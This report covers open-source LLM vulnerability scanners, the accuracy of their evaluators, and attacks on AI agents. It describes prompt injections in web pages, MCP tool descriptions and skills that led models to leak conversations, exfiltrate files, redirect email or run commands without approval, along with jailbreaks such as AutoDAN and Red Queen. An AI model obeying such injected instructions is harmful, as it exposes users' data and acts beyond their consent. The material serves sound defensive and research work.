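One of the twelve gaps that Microsoft's researchers listed in 2020 was the lack of attack tests that run automatically whenever developers prepare a new version of their software. Command-line scanners can largely fill this gap. A company can run a scan each time someone changes the model or its system prompt (the operator's standing instructions) and hold back the release if too many attacks succeed. The tools also suit small teams. *Red team your AI model with garak* (Aracan, 2026), a tutorial from the software company Red Hat, is written for people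 who have just launched an internal chatbot and want to test it on hardware they already own.

The difficulty is choosing a threshold. AVID (2026), a public database of AI weaknesses, includes a garak result for rnj-1-instruct, a model from Essential AI. The model passed 46 of 58 attempts on one probe, so the attack success rate was about 21 per cent. If the attempts were independent, the true rate could plausibly be between 12 and 33 per cent. A new version that failed 8 attempts instead of 12 might be no safer.

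Derczynski and colleagues advise against using garak's results as a benchmark, because users can configure each run differently. A company can still compare its own releases if it keeps the same garak version, settings and detectors, but it will then miss attacks that NVIDIA adds in later versions.

### How a published attack becomes a test

To add an attack to garak, a contributor writes a short piece of Python code called a probe. It contains the prompts or a method for producing them, a stated goal, the name of a suitable detector and usually a link to the source. Other developers review the code, and the probe reaches users in the next release. Prompts from research papers are added to PyRIT in a similar way. For example, Microsoft's *API Reference* lists a function that downloads AdvBench, a published set of harmful requests.

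One of garak's early probes came from an attack on a real product. In 2023 Johann Rehberger, who writes the blog Embrace the Red, showed how a web page could make Microsoft's Bing Chat leak a user's conversation. Hidden text on the page told the chatbot to display an image whose web address contained a summary of the conversation. When the user's browser requested the image, it sent the summary to the attacker's server, without the user having to click on anything.

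Safety CLI's collection of garak release notes lists detection of this kind of attack under version 0.9.post3, which appeared on 29 June 2023, only 17 days after garak's first release. Garak's documentation still links the probe to Rehberger's post. The probe asks the model to write such an image address, and the detector looks for one in the reply. This tests only half of the attack, because data leaks only if the application also displays the image. Microsoft could therefore fix Bing Chat without changing the model, and the model might still fail garak's test.

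AutoDAN came from academic research, published by Xiaogeng Liu and colleagues in October 2023. It combines and alters existing jailbreak prompts and keeps the versions that work best. Safety CLI lists a probe for it in garak version 0.9.0.10, released on 20 December, about two and a half months after the paper. Generating prompts this way is slow, so garak also has a quicker version that reuses prompts from earlier runs.

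Discoveries can also start with a tool's developers and spread to other tools. Leon Derczynski, who created garak, described how language models can produce control codes for a terminal, the text window in which programmers type commands. The codes can change colours or move the cursor, and in some terminals they can do more dangerous things. A week later, Embrace The Red's *Terminal DiLLMa* extended the idea to applications that an attacker controls through prompt injection. In its attack library, Mindgard, a commercial vendor, credits Derczynski and the garak team for its own test. Microsoft's *Releases* lists a PyRIT converter for the same codes. The result for rnj-1-instruct comes from garak's probe for these codes.

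Derczynski and colleagues list the source of every probe in garak as of June 2024. The probes fall into 21 modules, or groups.

| Main source cited | Modules | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Research paper | 13 | AutoDAN and other DAN jailbreaks |
| Blog post, company report or social media post | 4 | Leaking a conversation through an image address |
| No outside account of an attack | 4 | Requests for help with malware |

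The clearest case study in this list is Rehberger's attack on Bing Chat. Some of the papers also involved real products or users. One module, for example, includes 666 jailbreak prompts that researchers had collected from online communities. By a strict count, one of the 21 modules came from a step-by-step account of an attack on a named product. A looser count would include several others.

Case studies have become more visible in garak since then. The module that began with Bing Chat now also cites attacks on Google Colab, Microsoft's test page for OpenAI models and Microsoft 365 Copilot (the EchoLeak attack). Rubinlake reports that PyRIT 1.0.0 adopted techniques from this module, so Rehberger's attack probably helped shape a Microsoft tool three years after he demonstrated it on a Microsoft product. NVIDIA's *Probe reference* includes a test, based on security research at Dropbox, that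 repeats the same token many times in a prompt to make the model behave erratically.

MITRE's catalogue contributed much less to garak. The tool's developers label each probe using several outside lists, including a ranking of risks by the security foundation OWASP, the AVID database and the EU AI Act. NVIDIA does not mention MITRE ATLAS among them. The Bing Chat module links mostly to blog posts by the people who found the attacks. Published attacks therefore supplied most of garak's contents, as TechTalks had expected in 2020, but they came directly from researchers. Derczynski and colleagues attribute the need for the tool to the rapid spread of language models into thousands of applications.

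### BlackIce and AVISE

By 2025 testers had many scanners to choose from, but installing them could take a long time. *BlackIce*, from Databricks, packages 14 open-source tools in a container, a ready-made software environment that runs the same way on different computers. Its developers took the idea from Kali Linux, an operating system that comes with the usual penetration-testing programs.

The container fixes the version of every tool, so two teams can repeat the same test. Simple scanners such as garak and Promptfoo each have their own environment, so their dependencies can't conflict with other tools'. PyRIT and other tools that users customise in Python share one environment so that a tester can combine them. Databricks also wrote a command-line program for Giskard, which didn't have one.

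This saves work, but success rates from different tools can't be compared because each tool keeps its own prompts and definition of success. Databricks selected the tools after studying industry reports, AI developers' own accounts of their tests, and red-teaming competitions. It lists six capabilities for the bundle, among them tests for prompt injection, data leakage and malicious model files. The list does not include poisoning or model theft, the two attacks that respondents to Microsoft's 2020 survey had chosen most often.

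AVISE, which Lempinen and colleagues at the University of Oulu released in April 2026, standardises how tests are run. Every test has four phases (set-up, attack, evaluation and report), and fixed data formats let developers replace one phase without rewriting the rest. Users decide how many times to repeat a test under the same conditions, which Lempinen and colleagues consider essential because most existing frameworks treat each run as an isolated event.

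Lempinen and colleagues demonstrated AVISE with a published jailbreak called Red Queen, in which the user claims to be worried about someone else's harmful plan and asks for help preventing it. Over several messages, the user tries to get the model to describe the plan in detail. Red Queen combines 40 scenarios with 14 kinds of harm to make 560 attacks. Lempinen and colleagues chose 25 of these by hand and added a language model that adapts the messages during the conversation. All nine recent models they tested were vulnerable to some extent.

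A second language model judged whether each attack had worked and was right 92 per cent of the time. This result is encouraging, but it covers only one type of attack and a small set of cases that the developers picked themselves. AVISE will become a standard only if other researchers write tests for it. Lempinen and colleagues criticised the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox for the same dependence.

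### Languages, images, sound and local rules

In 2024 all of garak's probes were in English. NVIDIA has since added some in Chinese, and garak's July 2025 release can translate prompts with Google Translate (NVIDIA, 2025). Translation is an easy way to cover many languages, but it carries over the assumptions of the original. A list of insults translated from English, for instance, won't include the ones that matter most in Hindi. *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies* (Srivastava, Janardhan and Jauhari, 2026) finds that most testing is still in English. It cites JailBench, a set of tests written for Chinese, which revealed weaknesses that English sets had missed.

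The scanners cover images and sound less thoroughly than text. garak's FigStep test puts a forbidden request into a picture of text, in case a model's safeguards only examine typed words. The same July 2025 release added tests that use sound, but NVIDIA's *Probe reference* lists only one of them, compared with well over a hundred for text. PyRIT can send and receive speech, even where there are no attacks that use it. Lempinen and colleagues cite a review that found many methods for testing systems that generate images but very few for sound or video.

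Harms specific to one organisation may be the hardest for a shared tool to find. A bank's assistant could refuse every request for slurs and malware and still quote an interest rate the bank doesn't offer. Srivastava and colleagues argue that tests of a banking chatbot must use questions about banking, and that an attack success rate from unrelated prompts can mislead. They propose reporting results for the two kinds of prompt separately.

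Promptfoo and Giskard generate attacks from a description of the application, but somebody at the bank still has to write down for the evaluator which promises the assistant may make, whose data it may show and when it must pass a customer to staff. Some of these rules depend on software outside the model. Derczynski and colleagues excluded faulty access controls from garak's scope in 2024. Garak now has a probe for agents that use tools, but a tester who wants to know whether one customer can see another's balance still has to examine the database permissions.

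## 2024 to 2026: how accurate the scanners are

The attack success rate that a language model scanner reports looks like a fact about the model, but it also depends on the scanner's evaluator. Erez, Hofman and colleagues (2026), in *When Scanners Lie*, include the evaluator in their definition:

ASR(E) = (1/N) · Σ E(xᵢ, M(xᵢ))

Here N is the number of attempts, xᵢ is one attack prompt and M(xᵢ) is the model's reply to it. The evaluator, E, gives each reply a 1 if the attack succeeded and a 0 if it failed. Replacing E can change the rate even if every prompt and reply stays the same.

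The choice of prompts also affects accuracy. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (*Comparison requires valid measurement*, 2026) examined ten supposedly harmful prompts about political activities from a large jailbreak study. They found that answering would clearly break OpenAI's policy in one case, might break it in seven and would be allowed in two. A model that helpfully answered all ten would be given a jailbreak success rate of 100 per cent.

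### Four scanners checked by hand

In *Insights and Current Gaps in Open-Source LLM Vulnerability Scanners*, Brokman, Hofman and colleagues (2024) at Fujitsu reported what they believed was the first hands-on comparison of these tools. They ran garak, PyRIT, Giskard and CyberSecEval against four language models, using about 5,000 prompts in all. They then labelled 1,045 attacks and replies by hand to see how often the scanners' evaluators were right. The table shows the jailbreak success rates that the scanners reported.

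| Scanner | Prompts | Command R | LLaMA 3 8B | Mistral Small | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| garak | 802 | 73% | 39% | 59% | 55% |
| CyberSecEval | 251 | 51% | 45% | 47% | 49% |
| PyRIT | 310 | 8% | 7% | 30% | 9% |
| Giskard | 90 | 57% | 10% | 18% | 8% |

In garak's results for GPT-4o, more than half of jailbreaks worked, compared with 8 per cent in Giskard's. The weakest model was Mistral Small according to PyRIT's results and Command R according to those of the other three scanners. Much of this variation probably arises because each scanner uses its own prompts.

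The evaluators also made errors. Brokman and colleagues put the error rate in detecting successful attacks at 37 per cent in the worst case, which was one of garak's groups of tests. PyRIT and Giskard, which mostly use language models as evaluators, did better than the two tools that rely on fixed rules. The exact ranking is uncertain because some of the published margins of error, such as 0.01 per cent, are too small for samples of about 120 replies. The researchers also left out ambiguous replies, so the evaluators may do worse on a full scan.

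Some of the mistakes were simple. One of Giskard's rules treated the word "unethical" as a sign of refusal, so it passed a reply in which the model said it was willing to produce unethical content. A garak rule matched only the label "ANTI-DAN:", so it missed a reply that left out the colon. One PyRIT test prompt asked for two answers, one normal and one jailbroken. The model refused in the first and explained how to hide one's online activity in the second. PyRIT's evaluator, a language model, identified the harmful half but counted any refusal as a failed attack.

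Case studies help less with a scanner's evaluator. A published attack gives a toolmaker prompts to copy, but the evaluator has to detect successful attacks in replies the original attacker never saw.

### Garak's evaluators against language models

The second Fujitsu study, from March 2026, shares two authors with the first, so it is not independent confirmation. Erez and colleagues tested garak 0.13.2 on three models: Mistral Small, Cohere's Command A and OpenAI's GPT-5-mini. They used up to 100 prompts from each of 25 attack categories and ran every scan three times, producing about 23,000 replies.

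Garak's own evaluator and the language model Grok-4.1 each scored every reply. Garak's evaluator follows fixed rules, such as keyword searches, in 82 per cent of cases. Grok-4.1 was given a general description of what counts as a successful attack. The two disagreed on more than 5 per cent of replies in 22 of the 25 categories, and on more than half of replies in six.

To help determine which evaluator was right, the researchers asked a third model, GPT-5.2, to judge the replies in those 22 categories without seeing the earlier verdicts. The table shows how often each evaluator agreed with GPT-5.2 in some of the categories.

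| Attack category | garak's evaluator | Grok-4.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Support for false claims | 2% | 94% |
| Malware | 21% | 95% |
| DAN jailbreaks | 66% | 92% |
| Controversial topics | 51% | 60% |
| Terminal control codes | 89% | 89% |
| Repeating training text | 88% | 79% |
| Average of all 22 | 72% | 89% |

A score of 2 per cent is far worse than guessing, which suggests that garak's rule and GPT-5.2 applied nearly opposite criteria for success. Without the two worst categories, garak's average would have been about 78 per cent.

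Outdated keywords may explain some of the other errors. One detector in garak counts an attack as successful unless the reply contains a known refusal phrase, and its list of phrases comes from old ChatGPT conversations. If a newer model refuses in different words, the detector would count the attack as successful.

Replacing the few worst evaluators with Grok-4.1 raised average accuracy to 82 per cent for an extra 15 cents per scan. Accuracy peaked at 89.9 per cent after 17 replacements. Replacing all 22 cost $5.25 and gave slightly lower accuracy, because garak's own rules were better in four categories.

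All these accuracy figures use GPT-5.2's verdicts as the reference. The paper's first author, who had a stake in the result, checked only 200 of the verdicts and agreed with 93 per cent. GPT-5.2 had counted ten failed attacks as successes and missed four successful ones. GPT-5.2 and Grok-4.1 may also share blind spots, which would make Grok-4.1 look better than it is. That could hardly explain a gap between 2 and 94 per cent, but the smaller gap for controversial topics means little.

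Erez and colleagues also report that success rates can vary by up to 33 percentage points either way depending on the evaluator. This limit is calculated, and nobody observed a shift that large. For each category, they used the share of replies that Grok-4.1 and GPT-5.2 labeled differently as the margin. If the two models label 20 of 100 replies differently, their success rates differ by 20 points only if every disagreement goes the same way. If each model labels as successes ten replies that the other labels as failures, the rates are identical. By the same method, the accuracy figure for controversial topics would give a margin of about 40 points, so 33 may not be the maximum.

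### Judges that do little better than chance

*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) casts much more doubt on using language models as evaluators. It compares the verdicts of four specialised judge models with 6,642 human labels. On a set with equal numbers of harmful and harmless replies, the judges were right only slightly more than half the time.

The result differs so much from Fujitsu's partly because the researchers labelled only replies that another automated judge had already flagged as harmful, which removed most of the plain refusals. Refusals are easy to judge and often make up much of a scan, so the four judges would probably have done better on a complete scan. The judges were also older and smaller than Grok-4.1.

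However, the result matters for a scanner's hit log, which contains only replies that an evaluator has flagged. By the paper's counts, people considered only 22 per cent of the flagged replies (1,437) harmful. A developer who trusted such a log would spend most of their time on attacks that had failed.

Using several judges didn't solve the problem. For some harmful requests, the four judges in *A Coin Flip for Safety* were almost unanimous but wrong. Erez and colleagues found that a majority vote of three language models was right 88 per cent of the time, slightly less often than Grok-4.1 alone. These findings are also a reason for caution about Fujitsu's accuracy figures, which measure how often one automated evaluator agrees with another.

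### Correcting the success rate

An inaccurate evaluator can still report a nearly correct total. If 100 of 1,000 attacks succeed, an evaluator that catches 63 per cent of them and wrongly flags 5 per cent of the failed attacks will report 108 successes, 45 of them false.

| | Flagged as success | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack succeeded | 63 | 37 | 100 |
| Attack failed | 45 | 855 | 900 |
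| Total | 108 | 892 | 1,000 |

The scanner reports a rate of 10.8 per cent, close to the true 10 per cent, but 45 of its 108 reported successes are false and it misses 37 real ones. If the developers fixed every weakness, the next scan would still report about 50 successes, and they might conclude that their work had solved only half the problem.

Chouldechova and colleagues give the relationship between the true rate, α, and the rate a scanner will report on average:

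reported rate = TPR · α + FPR · (1 − α)

TPR, the true positive rate, is the share of real successes that the evaluator catches. FPR, the false positive rate, is the share of failed attacks that it wrongly flags. Solving for α gives a correction:

α = (reported rate − FPR) / (TPR − FPR) = (0.108 − 0.05) / (0.63 − 0.05) = 0.10

The correction recovers the true rate but doesn't identify the 45 false successes or the 37 missed ones. Rogan and Gladen published the formula in 1978, and epidemiologists have long used it to allow for errors in diagnostic tests. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) applies it to language models, estimating the two error rates from a sample of replies with known correct labels.

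The formula works only if the evaluator is better than guessing. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) notes that the formula assumes TPR is higher than FPR. If the two rates are equal, the formula divides by zero, and if they are close, a small error in either one causes a large error in the answer.

A small labelled sample also makes the correction unreliable, even with a reasonable evaluator. If the company in the example labels 100 failed attacks and finds that the evaluator wrongly flagged five, the true FPR could plausibly be anywhere from 2 to 11 per cent. At an FPR of 2 per cent, the corrected success rate is 14 per cent, but at 11 per cent it falls just below zero, which is impossible. The company would need to label many more replies to learn much from the correction.

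Comparing two models is harder still, because an evaluator may handle one model's writing style better than another's. In an example from Chouldechova and colleagues, attacks succeed half the time against both systems, and the evaluator judges 80 per cent of each system's replies correctly. But it counts 46 per cent of attacks as successful against the first system and 60 per cent against the second. These figures imply a TPR of 76 per cent and an FPR of 16 per cent for the first system, and 90 and 30 per cent for the second. If a tester measured the error rates on the first system and used them for both, the corrected success rates would be 50 and 73 per cent, which would widen the gap from 14 points to 23 even though the true rates are equal.

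Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found a real case of this with exam questions rather than attacks. An evaluator was much better at marking one model's biology answers than another's. Applying the same error rates to both models put them in the wrong order, with apparently high confidence. Fiedler recommends measuring the difference between TPR and FPR separately for each model before trusting any correction.

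### Why a clean scan does not show safety

A clean scan doesn't prove that a system is safe, even with a perfect evaluator. If each attempt had a 1 per cent chance of working, all 300 attempts in a scan would still fail about one time in 20, so a clean scan of that length can't confidently rule out a weakness of that size. Chouldechova and colleagues calculate that an attacker who made 392 attempts at the same odds would have a 98 per cent chance of at least one success.

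They chose 392 because one published jailbreak method made that many attempts per request. Its inventors reported a success rate of 89 per cent for it and 31 per cent for a rival method, which they scored on only one reply per request. Chouldechova and colleagues then asked LLaMA 2 a set of 160 unaltered questions, 50 times each, with a setting that made its replies unusually varied. For 83 per cent of the questions, their evaluator counted at least one reply as harmful. The set included the doubtful political prompts, so the figure probably exaggerates the danger, but it shows how often repetition alone can produce a harmful reply.

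A determined attacker can read a refusal, work out what caused it and write a prompt that the scanner's developers never thought of. A fixed test set measures the model's average performance on the prompts it contains, so it can miss the weakest point, which is what the attacker is looking for. Adding more prompts of the same kind makes the average more precise but reveals little about other kinds of attack.

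Scanners that adapt their attacks during a conversation come closer to this behaviour, but they rely even more on the evaluator. In PyRIT's multi-turn attacks, the evaluator also decides whether the conversation continues. If it mistakes a refusal for a success, the attack may stop before it has properly tested the model. If the attack runs to the end and fails, the tester learns only that this automated attacker could not break the model.

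Repeated attempts also produce more false alarms. Suppose a model never misbehaves, but the evaluator wrongly flags 5 per cent of its replies and these errors are independent. If the scanner collects five replies to each prompt, about 23 per cent of prompts will appear to have worked at least once. With 50 replies to each prompt, 92 per cent will.

*A Coin Flip for Safety* describes this problem with Best-of-N, an attack that retries a request up to 10,000 times with small random changes. In one comparison, Best-of-N had the highest reported success rate of the attacks tested, but the lowest after correcting for false alarms. The paper recommends collecting several flagged replies for each request instead of stopping at the first.

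### Commercial scanners

None of the studies above tested a commercial scanner, so the error rates they report can't be used to judge one. A commercial scanner may have a better evaluator, but buyers need evidence of that. They could ask the vendor for the evaluator's true and false positive rates on human-labelled replies, preferably from a model like their own, because an attack success rate alone doesn't show how accurate the evaluator is.

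Brokman and colleagues want regulators to set a minimum accuracy for evaluators. If a scanner fell below the minimum for one kind of attack, its maker could not claim that it detected that kind, however many prompts the scanner contained. Brokman and colleagues also propose a shared platform where developers could compare their scanners on the same tests.

A scanner can also correctly flag a file as unsafe but give the wrong reason. *SkillSecurer* (2026) presents a tool for checking the add-on instructions that agents load and compares it with open-source scanners from Cisco, NVIDIA and Tencent. The researchers planted a known prompt injection in each file, then checked whether a scanner's warning was about the injection or something unrelated. A buyer could test a commercial product the same way, by planting a few weaknesses and reading what it reports.

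### The toolmakers' response

NVIDIA has changed garak considerably since the version that Fujitsu tested in 2026. According to AppSec Santa, a site that reviews security tools, version 0.14.1 added confidence intervals and version 0.15.0 added a new refusal detector. The new detector is a small language model trained on about 19,900 synthetic examples, so it doesn't depend on a list of phrases. The figures from Erez and colleagues may therefore make the current version, 0.18.0, look less accurate than it is.

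NVIDIA also tests garak's detectors against labelled replies, though some of the labels come from language models and some detectors have no results yet. It may have begun this work before the 2026 study appeared, because a sample results file in garak's *Detector Quality Metrics* has a date in January. The page ranks detectors by their F1 score, which combines precision (the share of flagged replies that are real successes) with recall (another name for the true positive rate):

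F1 = 2 · precision · recall / (precision + recall)

The evaluator in the worked example has a precision of 58 per cent and a recall of 63 per cent, which gives an F1 score of 0.61. NVIDIA would rate it "good", although it misses 37 of every 100 successful attacks and is wrong about two-fifths of the replies it flags. If half the attacks in the labelled set had succeeded instead of a tenth, the same evaluator would have scored 0.75. A good F1 score may therefore be little guide to an evaluator's accuracy in a scan where few attacks succeed.

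The new confidence intervals account for detector error only if NVIDIA has measured it. Otherwise, according to garak's *Reporting*, the software assumes a perfect detector. A narrow interval may then mean only that the scan included many attempts. The reports also now show how many prompts worked at least once in several attempts. If five prompts each work once in five tries, the ordinary success rate is 20 per cent and the new figure is 100 per cent. The new figure is closer to what a persistent attacker would achieve, but false alarms inflate this kind of figure most.

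Garak also grades each model against other recent models. Garak's *Calibration* warns that a model can do well in this comparison despite failing many tests, if the others failed them too. The comparison doesn't remove evaluator error, since an evaluator may judge some models more accurately than others.

The toolmakers accept much of the criticism. Rubinlake's *Garak Assess* reports that, according to Garak's own FAQ, the tool's scores have no scientific validity as a standard scale. It adds that people need to review hits before acting on them. Promptfoo's *Why Attack Success Rate (ASR) Isn't Comparable Across Jailbreak Papers* says that differences in prompts and in what counts as an attempt or a success can move the rate by 50 points or more.

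Chouldechova and most of her co-authors work for Microsoft, which makes PyRIT. They want testers to publish an evaluator's accuracy separately for each model and each kind of attack. They mainly criticise comparisons between success rates, and still see value in red teaming to find examples of bad behaviour. If a scanner finds one reply that leaks a customer's address, a developer can confirm the leak by reading the reply, whatever the overall success rate.

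## 2025 to 2026: attacks on AI agents and the tools that followed

Most of the scanners described so far check what a language model writes. An agent can also send an email, run a command or change a price, so a successful attack may do irreversible damage. Researchers published several attacks on agents in 2025 and early 2026. Tools for finding the same weaknesses often followed within days, and often came from the company that had published the attack.

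### What changes when a model can act

People usually attack a chatbot by typing into it. An agent reads web pages, emails, files and the output of other software as it works, and any of these can contain a prompt injection, so an attacker may not need access to the agent. *MATRA* (2026), which presents a method for assessing the risks of a particular agent, gives the example of a software developer whose agent helps with customer support. A malicious customer can attack that agent just by sending a convincing email that contains instructions.

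The programmer Simon Willison considers two kinds of agent dangerous. The first can act on the user's behalf and also reads text from strangers. The second has private data, reads text from strangers and can send data out. Many useful agents fit both descriptions.

Developers often connect agents to tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard that Anthropic introduced in November 2024. An MCP server is a program that offers one or more tools, such as a calculator or an email service, with a written description of each. The agent's model reads these descriptions to decide which tool to use and how. If a stranger wrote the server, the stranger's text can therefore enter the model's input before the agent has used any of the server's tools.

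Another way to extend an agent is to add a skill, which is a folder of written instructions, sometimes with program files, for a particular job such as summarising videos. The agent loads the instructions when it needs to do that job. A skill usually has all the permissions of the agent that runs it. A harmful skill may contain no program code for a conventional scanner to find.

### Malicious tool descriptions, April 2025

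Invariant Labs' *MCP Security Notification*, published on 1 April 2025, demonstrated an attack through tool descriptions. Luca Beurer-Kellner and Marc Fischer of Invariant, a Swiss company, made a tool that appeared to add two numbers. Its description also contained instructions for the model to read private files and pass their contents to the tool without telling the user. Cursor, a popular programming agent, followed the instructions. It asked the user to approve the step, but the approval window showed a shortened request that left out the stolen data.

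In another experiment, Invariant connected Cursor to a trusted email tool and a malicious calculator. The calculator's description included a false rule about sending email, which led Cursor to send the user's messages to the attacker instead of the intended recipient. The attack did not require Cursor to use the calculator. Invariant also warned that a server could show a harmless description until the user approved it and then change it.

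Ten days later, on 11 April, Invariant Labs' *Introducing MCP-Scan* (2025) announced a free scanner by the same two authors. The scanner finds the MCP servers listed in an agent's configuration files, connects to them and downloads their tool descriptions. It checks these on the user's computer and also sends them to Invariant, whose models look for hidden instructions. It reports descriptions that refer to another server's tools. It also stores a fingerprint of each description so that the next scan can detect changes.

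A fingerprint reveals a change of even one character, but it can't distinguish an attack from a corrected spelling mistake. The checks cover only a tool's description, so a server with an honest description could still misuse the data it receives.

Invariant had a commercial interest in the disclosure. It already recommended its own security products in its article of 1 April, and when it launched MCP-Scan, it invited readers to sign up for early access to one of them, Guardrails. MCP-Scan relied on Guardrails to identify malicious instructions, so an important part of the scanner probably existed before the disclosure. According to SiliconANGLE's *Snyk acquires Invariant Labs to expand AI agent security capabilities* (2025), the company split off from the university ETH Zurich in 2024 and made tools for building secure agents. This work began before the tool-description attack, but the attack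 largely determined what MCP-Scan looked for, since the scanner's checks closely match the attacks in the article.

The security company Snyk (2025) announced on 24 June, twelve weeks after the disclosure, that it had bought Invariant.

### OpenClaw, January and February 2026

OpenClaw is an open-source personal assistant that Peter Steinberger released in late 2025 and renamed twice. It runs on the user's own computer, takes requests through services such as WhatsApp, and can run commands, control a web browser and remember earlier conversations. *Exploring the Security Risks of AI Assistants like OpenClaw* (McCauley, Schulz and colleagues, 2026) reports that it quickly gained over 100,000 stars on GitHub.

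On 9 February 2026, MITRE (2026) published an investigation of OpenClaw with four new ATLAS case studies. The oldest was only 15 days old.

| Date | Case | What an attacker could do |
|---|---|---|
| 25 January | Control pages left open to the internet | Read stored passwords and give the agent commands |
| 26 January | A poisoned skill in the marketplace | Run programs on the user's computer |
| 1 February | A malicious link | Take over the computer after one click |
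| 3 February | Hidden instructions in a web page | Keep sending the agent commands from outside |

In the 25 January case, a researcher found hundreds of these open pages. Jamieson O'Reilly, a professional penetration tester, similarly warned that anyone who reached a badly configured page could read every credential the agent used (Krebs on Security, 2026). The number of installations grew quickly, and by 31 January the internet-scanning company Censys had counted 21,639 that were reachable from the internet (SecurityWeek, *OpenClaw Security Issues Continue as SecureClaw Open Source Tool Debuts*, 2026), though not all were necessarily open to attack.

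The poisoned skill was a demonstration. The researchers also exploited a marketplace weakness to give the skill more than 4,000 downloads in an hour, which made it look trustworthy.

MITRE gives a CVE identifier, CVE-2026-25253, for only one of the four cases, the malicious link. The link exploited a fairly ordinary software bug and did not depend on fooling a language model. depthfirst's *1-Click RCE To Steal Your OpenClaw Data and Keys (CVE-2026-25253)* (2026) explains that the company's code scanner connected three operations in different files, each harmless alone, that together could leak a login token. A researcher at depthfirst then combined this with a second flaw found by hand. OpenClaw released a fix on 29 January, three days before depthfirst published the details. SecurityWeek reports that the fix was incomplete and that OpenClaw quickly released another.

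The fourth case came from McCauley and colleagues at HiddenLayer, which had earlier demonstrated an attack on safetensors models. They made a web page that imitated the markers OpenClaw uses to separate control messages from other text. The model then ran a command without the user's approval, and the command planted instructions that the agent would read again in later sessions.

MITRE reported seven new techniques from the investigation and suggested countermeasures such as restricting which tools an agent can use after reading untrusted text. It listed countermeasures as still under investigation for three techniques: malicious links, escaping from a restricted environment, and changing the agent's configuration.

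Researchers had carried out all four attacks, but criminals were also using ClawHub, the marketplace for OpenClaw skills. In *ClawHavoc* (2026), Koi audited all 2,857 skills there and found 341 malicious ones, 335 of them apparently from a single campaign. The instructions told users to install an extra program, which was malware that stole passwords and cryptocurrency. By 16 February Koi had found 824 malicious skills among more than 10,700, a share of about 8 per cent, down from about 12. Some of the new ones were disguised as security scanners.

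Snyk (2026) published its own audit on 5 February. Of the 3,984 skills audited, 1,467 had some security flaw, including careless handling of passwords, though the article's headline describes them as malicious payloads. Snyk confirmed malicious content in 76 skills, or about 2 per cent. The difference from Koi's figure may reflect stricter confirmation, removals by ClawHub or the inclusion of a second marketplace.

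### SecureClaw and the other OpenClaw tools

Adversa AI (2026) announced SecureClaw, a free tool with two parts, on 15 February, six days after MITRE's report. A plugin checks an installation for problems such as open control pages and weak file permissions, and can correct some of them. A skill gives the agent 15 rules, such as asking for approval before risky actions. Adversa's co-founder Alex Polyakov explained in Help Net Security's *SecureClaw* that both parts are needed because an attacker who can inject instructions may persuade the agent to ignore the skill, whereas ordinary code enforces the plugin's settings. Polyakov kept the rules to about 1,150 tokens because models follow long instructions less reliably.

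Adversa AI's *SecureClaw* lists 17 techniques from MITRE's OpenClaw investigation and matches its protections to 14 of them and to all four case studies. Version 2.1 added a check for the control markers that HiddenLayer had imitated, and Adversa cites MITRE's description of that attack as the reason. This is unusually direct evidence that a published case study led to a feature in a tool. However, Polyakov told Help Net Security that the latest update had added the formal matching with ATLAS, so MITRE's report probably influenced a tool that Adversa was already building.

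The match with 14 techniques also doesn't show how many attacks SecureClaw stops. Polyakov described thorough red teaming of the tool as future work and acknowledged to SecurityWeek that SecureClaw did not solve prompt injection.

Chang, Narajala and Habler explain that their team at Cisco originally decided to build Skill Scanner for skills used by Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex, and that OpenClaw's rapid rise gave them a good opportunity to announce it. They demonstrated it on a skill called "What Would Elon Do?", which sent data to an outside server. Somebody had also inflated the skill's popularity. The scanner reported nine problems, two of them critical. This was probably the poisoned skill in MITRE's second case. Cisco (2026) then announced DefenseClaw, which records an agent's actions, and planned to release it on 27 March.

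The table compares what each company reported with what it offered.

| Company | Published finding | Tool it offered | What it had already |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invariant Labs | Malicious tool descriptions | MCP-Scan | Guardrails, used by the scanner |
| depthfirst | Malicious link in OpenClaw | Its code scanner | The same scanner |
| Koi | 341 malicious skills | Clawdex, a lookup service | Research on other software marketplaces |
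| Snyk | 76 malicious skills | MCP-Scan for skills | MCP-Scan, from buying Invariant |
| Cisco | Test of a malicious skill | Skill Scanner | Work on skills for other agents |
| Adversa AI | Analysis of OpenClaw's risks | SecureClaw | A commercial red-teaming service |

Each finding helped advertise a tool from the same company, though many of the tools were free. This is a reason to check the numbers, as Snyk's headline shows, but the attacks were real. OpenClaw fixed the link flaw, and Koi published identifying details of the malware. Only Clawdex and SecureClaw were made specifically for OpenClaw. Other companies mostly adapted something they already had, and depthfirst's tool produced the case study, the reverse of the expected order.

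OpenClaw appointed O'Reilly as its lead security adviser and arranged for VirusTotal, a service that combines many antivirus products, to scan every skill in ClawHub. A language model at VirusTotal also analyzes each skill's whole package. ClawHub approves skills that the model rates harmless, puts warnings on suspicious ones and blocks malicious ones, and it repeats the scans every day. OpenClaw cites documented attacks on agent platforms as a reason for the scans, but warns that the scans can miss a carefully written prompt injection.

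### How well the skill scanners work

ClawHub's scanners flag very different skills. *Context Matters* (2026) found that OpenClaw's own scanner marked as many as 42 per cent of ClawHub skills as suspicious, while VirusTotal marked 36 per cent and Cisco's tool marked 17 per cent.

*ClawHub Security Signals* (Koc, Rivera and colleagues, 2026) examines 67,453 skills that ClawHub had checked with three scanners: VirusTotal, a set of fixed rules, and NVIDIA's SkillSpector. Only 468 skills drew warnings from all three, and 82 per cent of flagged skills drew a warning from just one. The researchers, who work for the OpenClaw Foundation and NVIDIA, attribute this mainly to differences in what the scanners examine. VirusTotal looks for known malware in files, while SkillSpector looks for risky instructions and excessive permissions. Of the 206 skills that ClawHub classed as malicious, VirusTotal flagged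 150 and SkillSpector flagged 14. But SkillSpector flagged about three-quarters of the 25,504 skills classed as merely suspicious.

These figures can't show which scanner is right. A language model produced nearly all of ClawHub's verdicts after being given the scanners' results, so the verdicts partly summarize those results. *Scan the Skill, Govern the Action* (2026) notes that nobody had published any scanner's detection rate for this collection, and that a clean rating doesn't prove a skill harmless.

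Two later studies measured detection on skills with known labels.

| Study | Scanner | Malicious skills caught | Harmless skills flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| *MaliciousSkillBench* (2026) | Cisco, local checks | 2.5% | 1.1% |
| *MaliciousSkillBench* | SkillSpector, fixed rules only | 0% | 0.6% |
| *MaliciousSkillBench* | SkillFortify | 25% | 50% |
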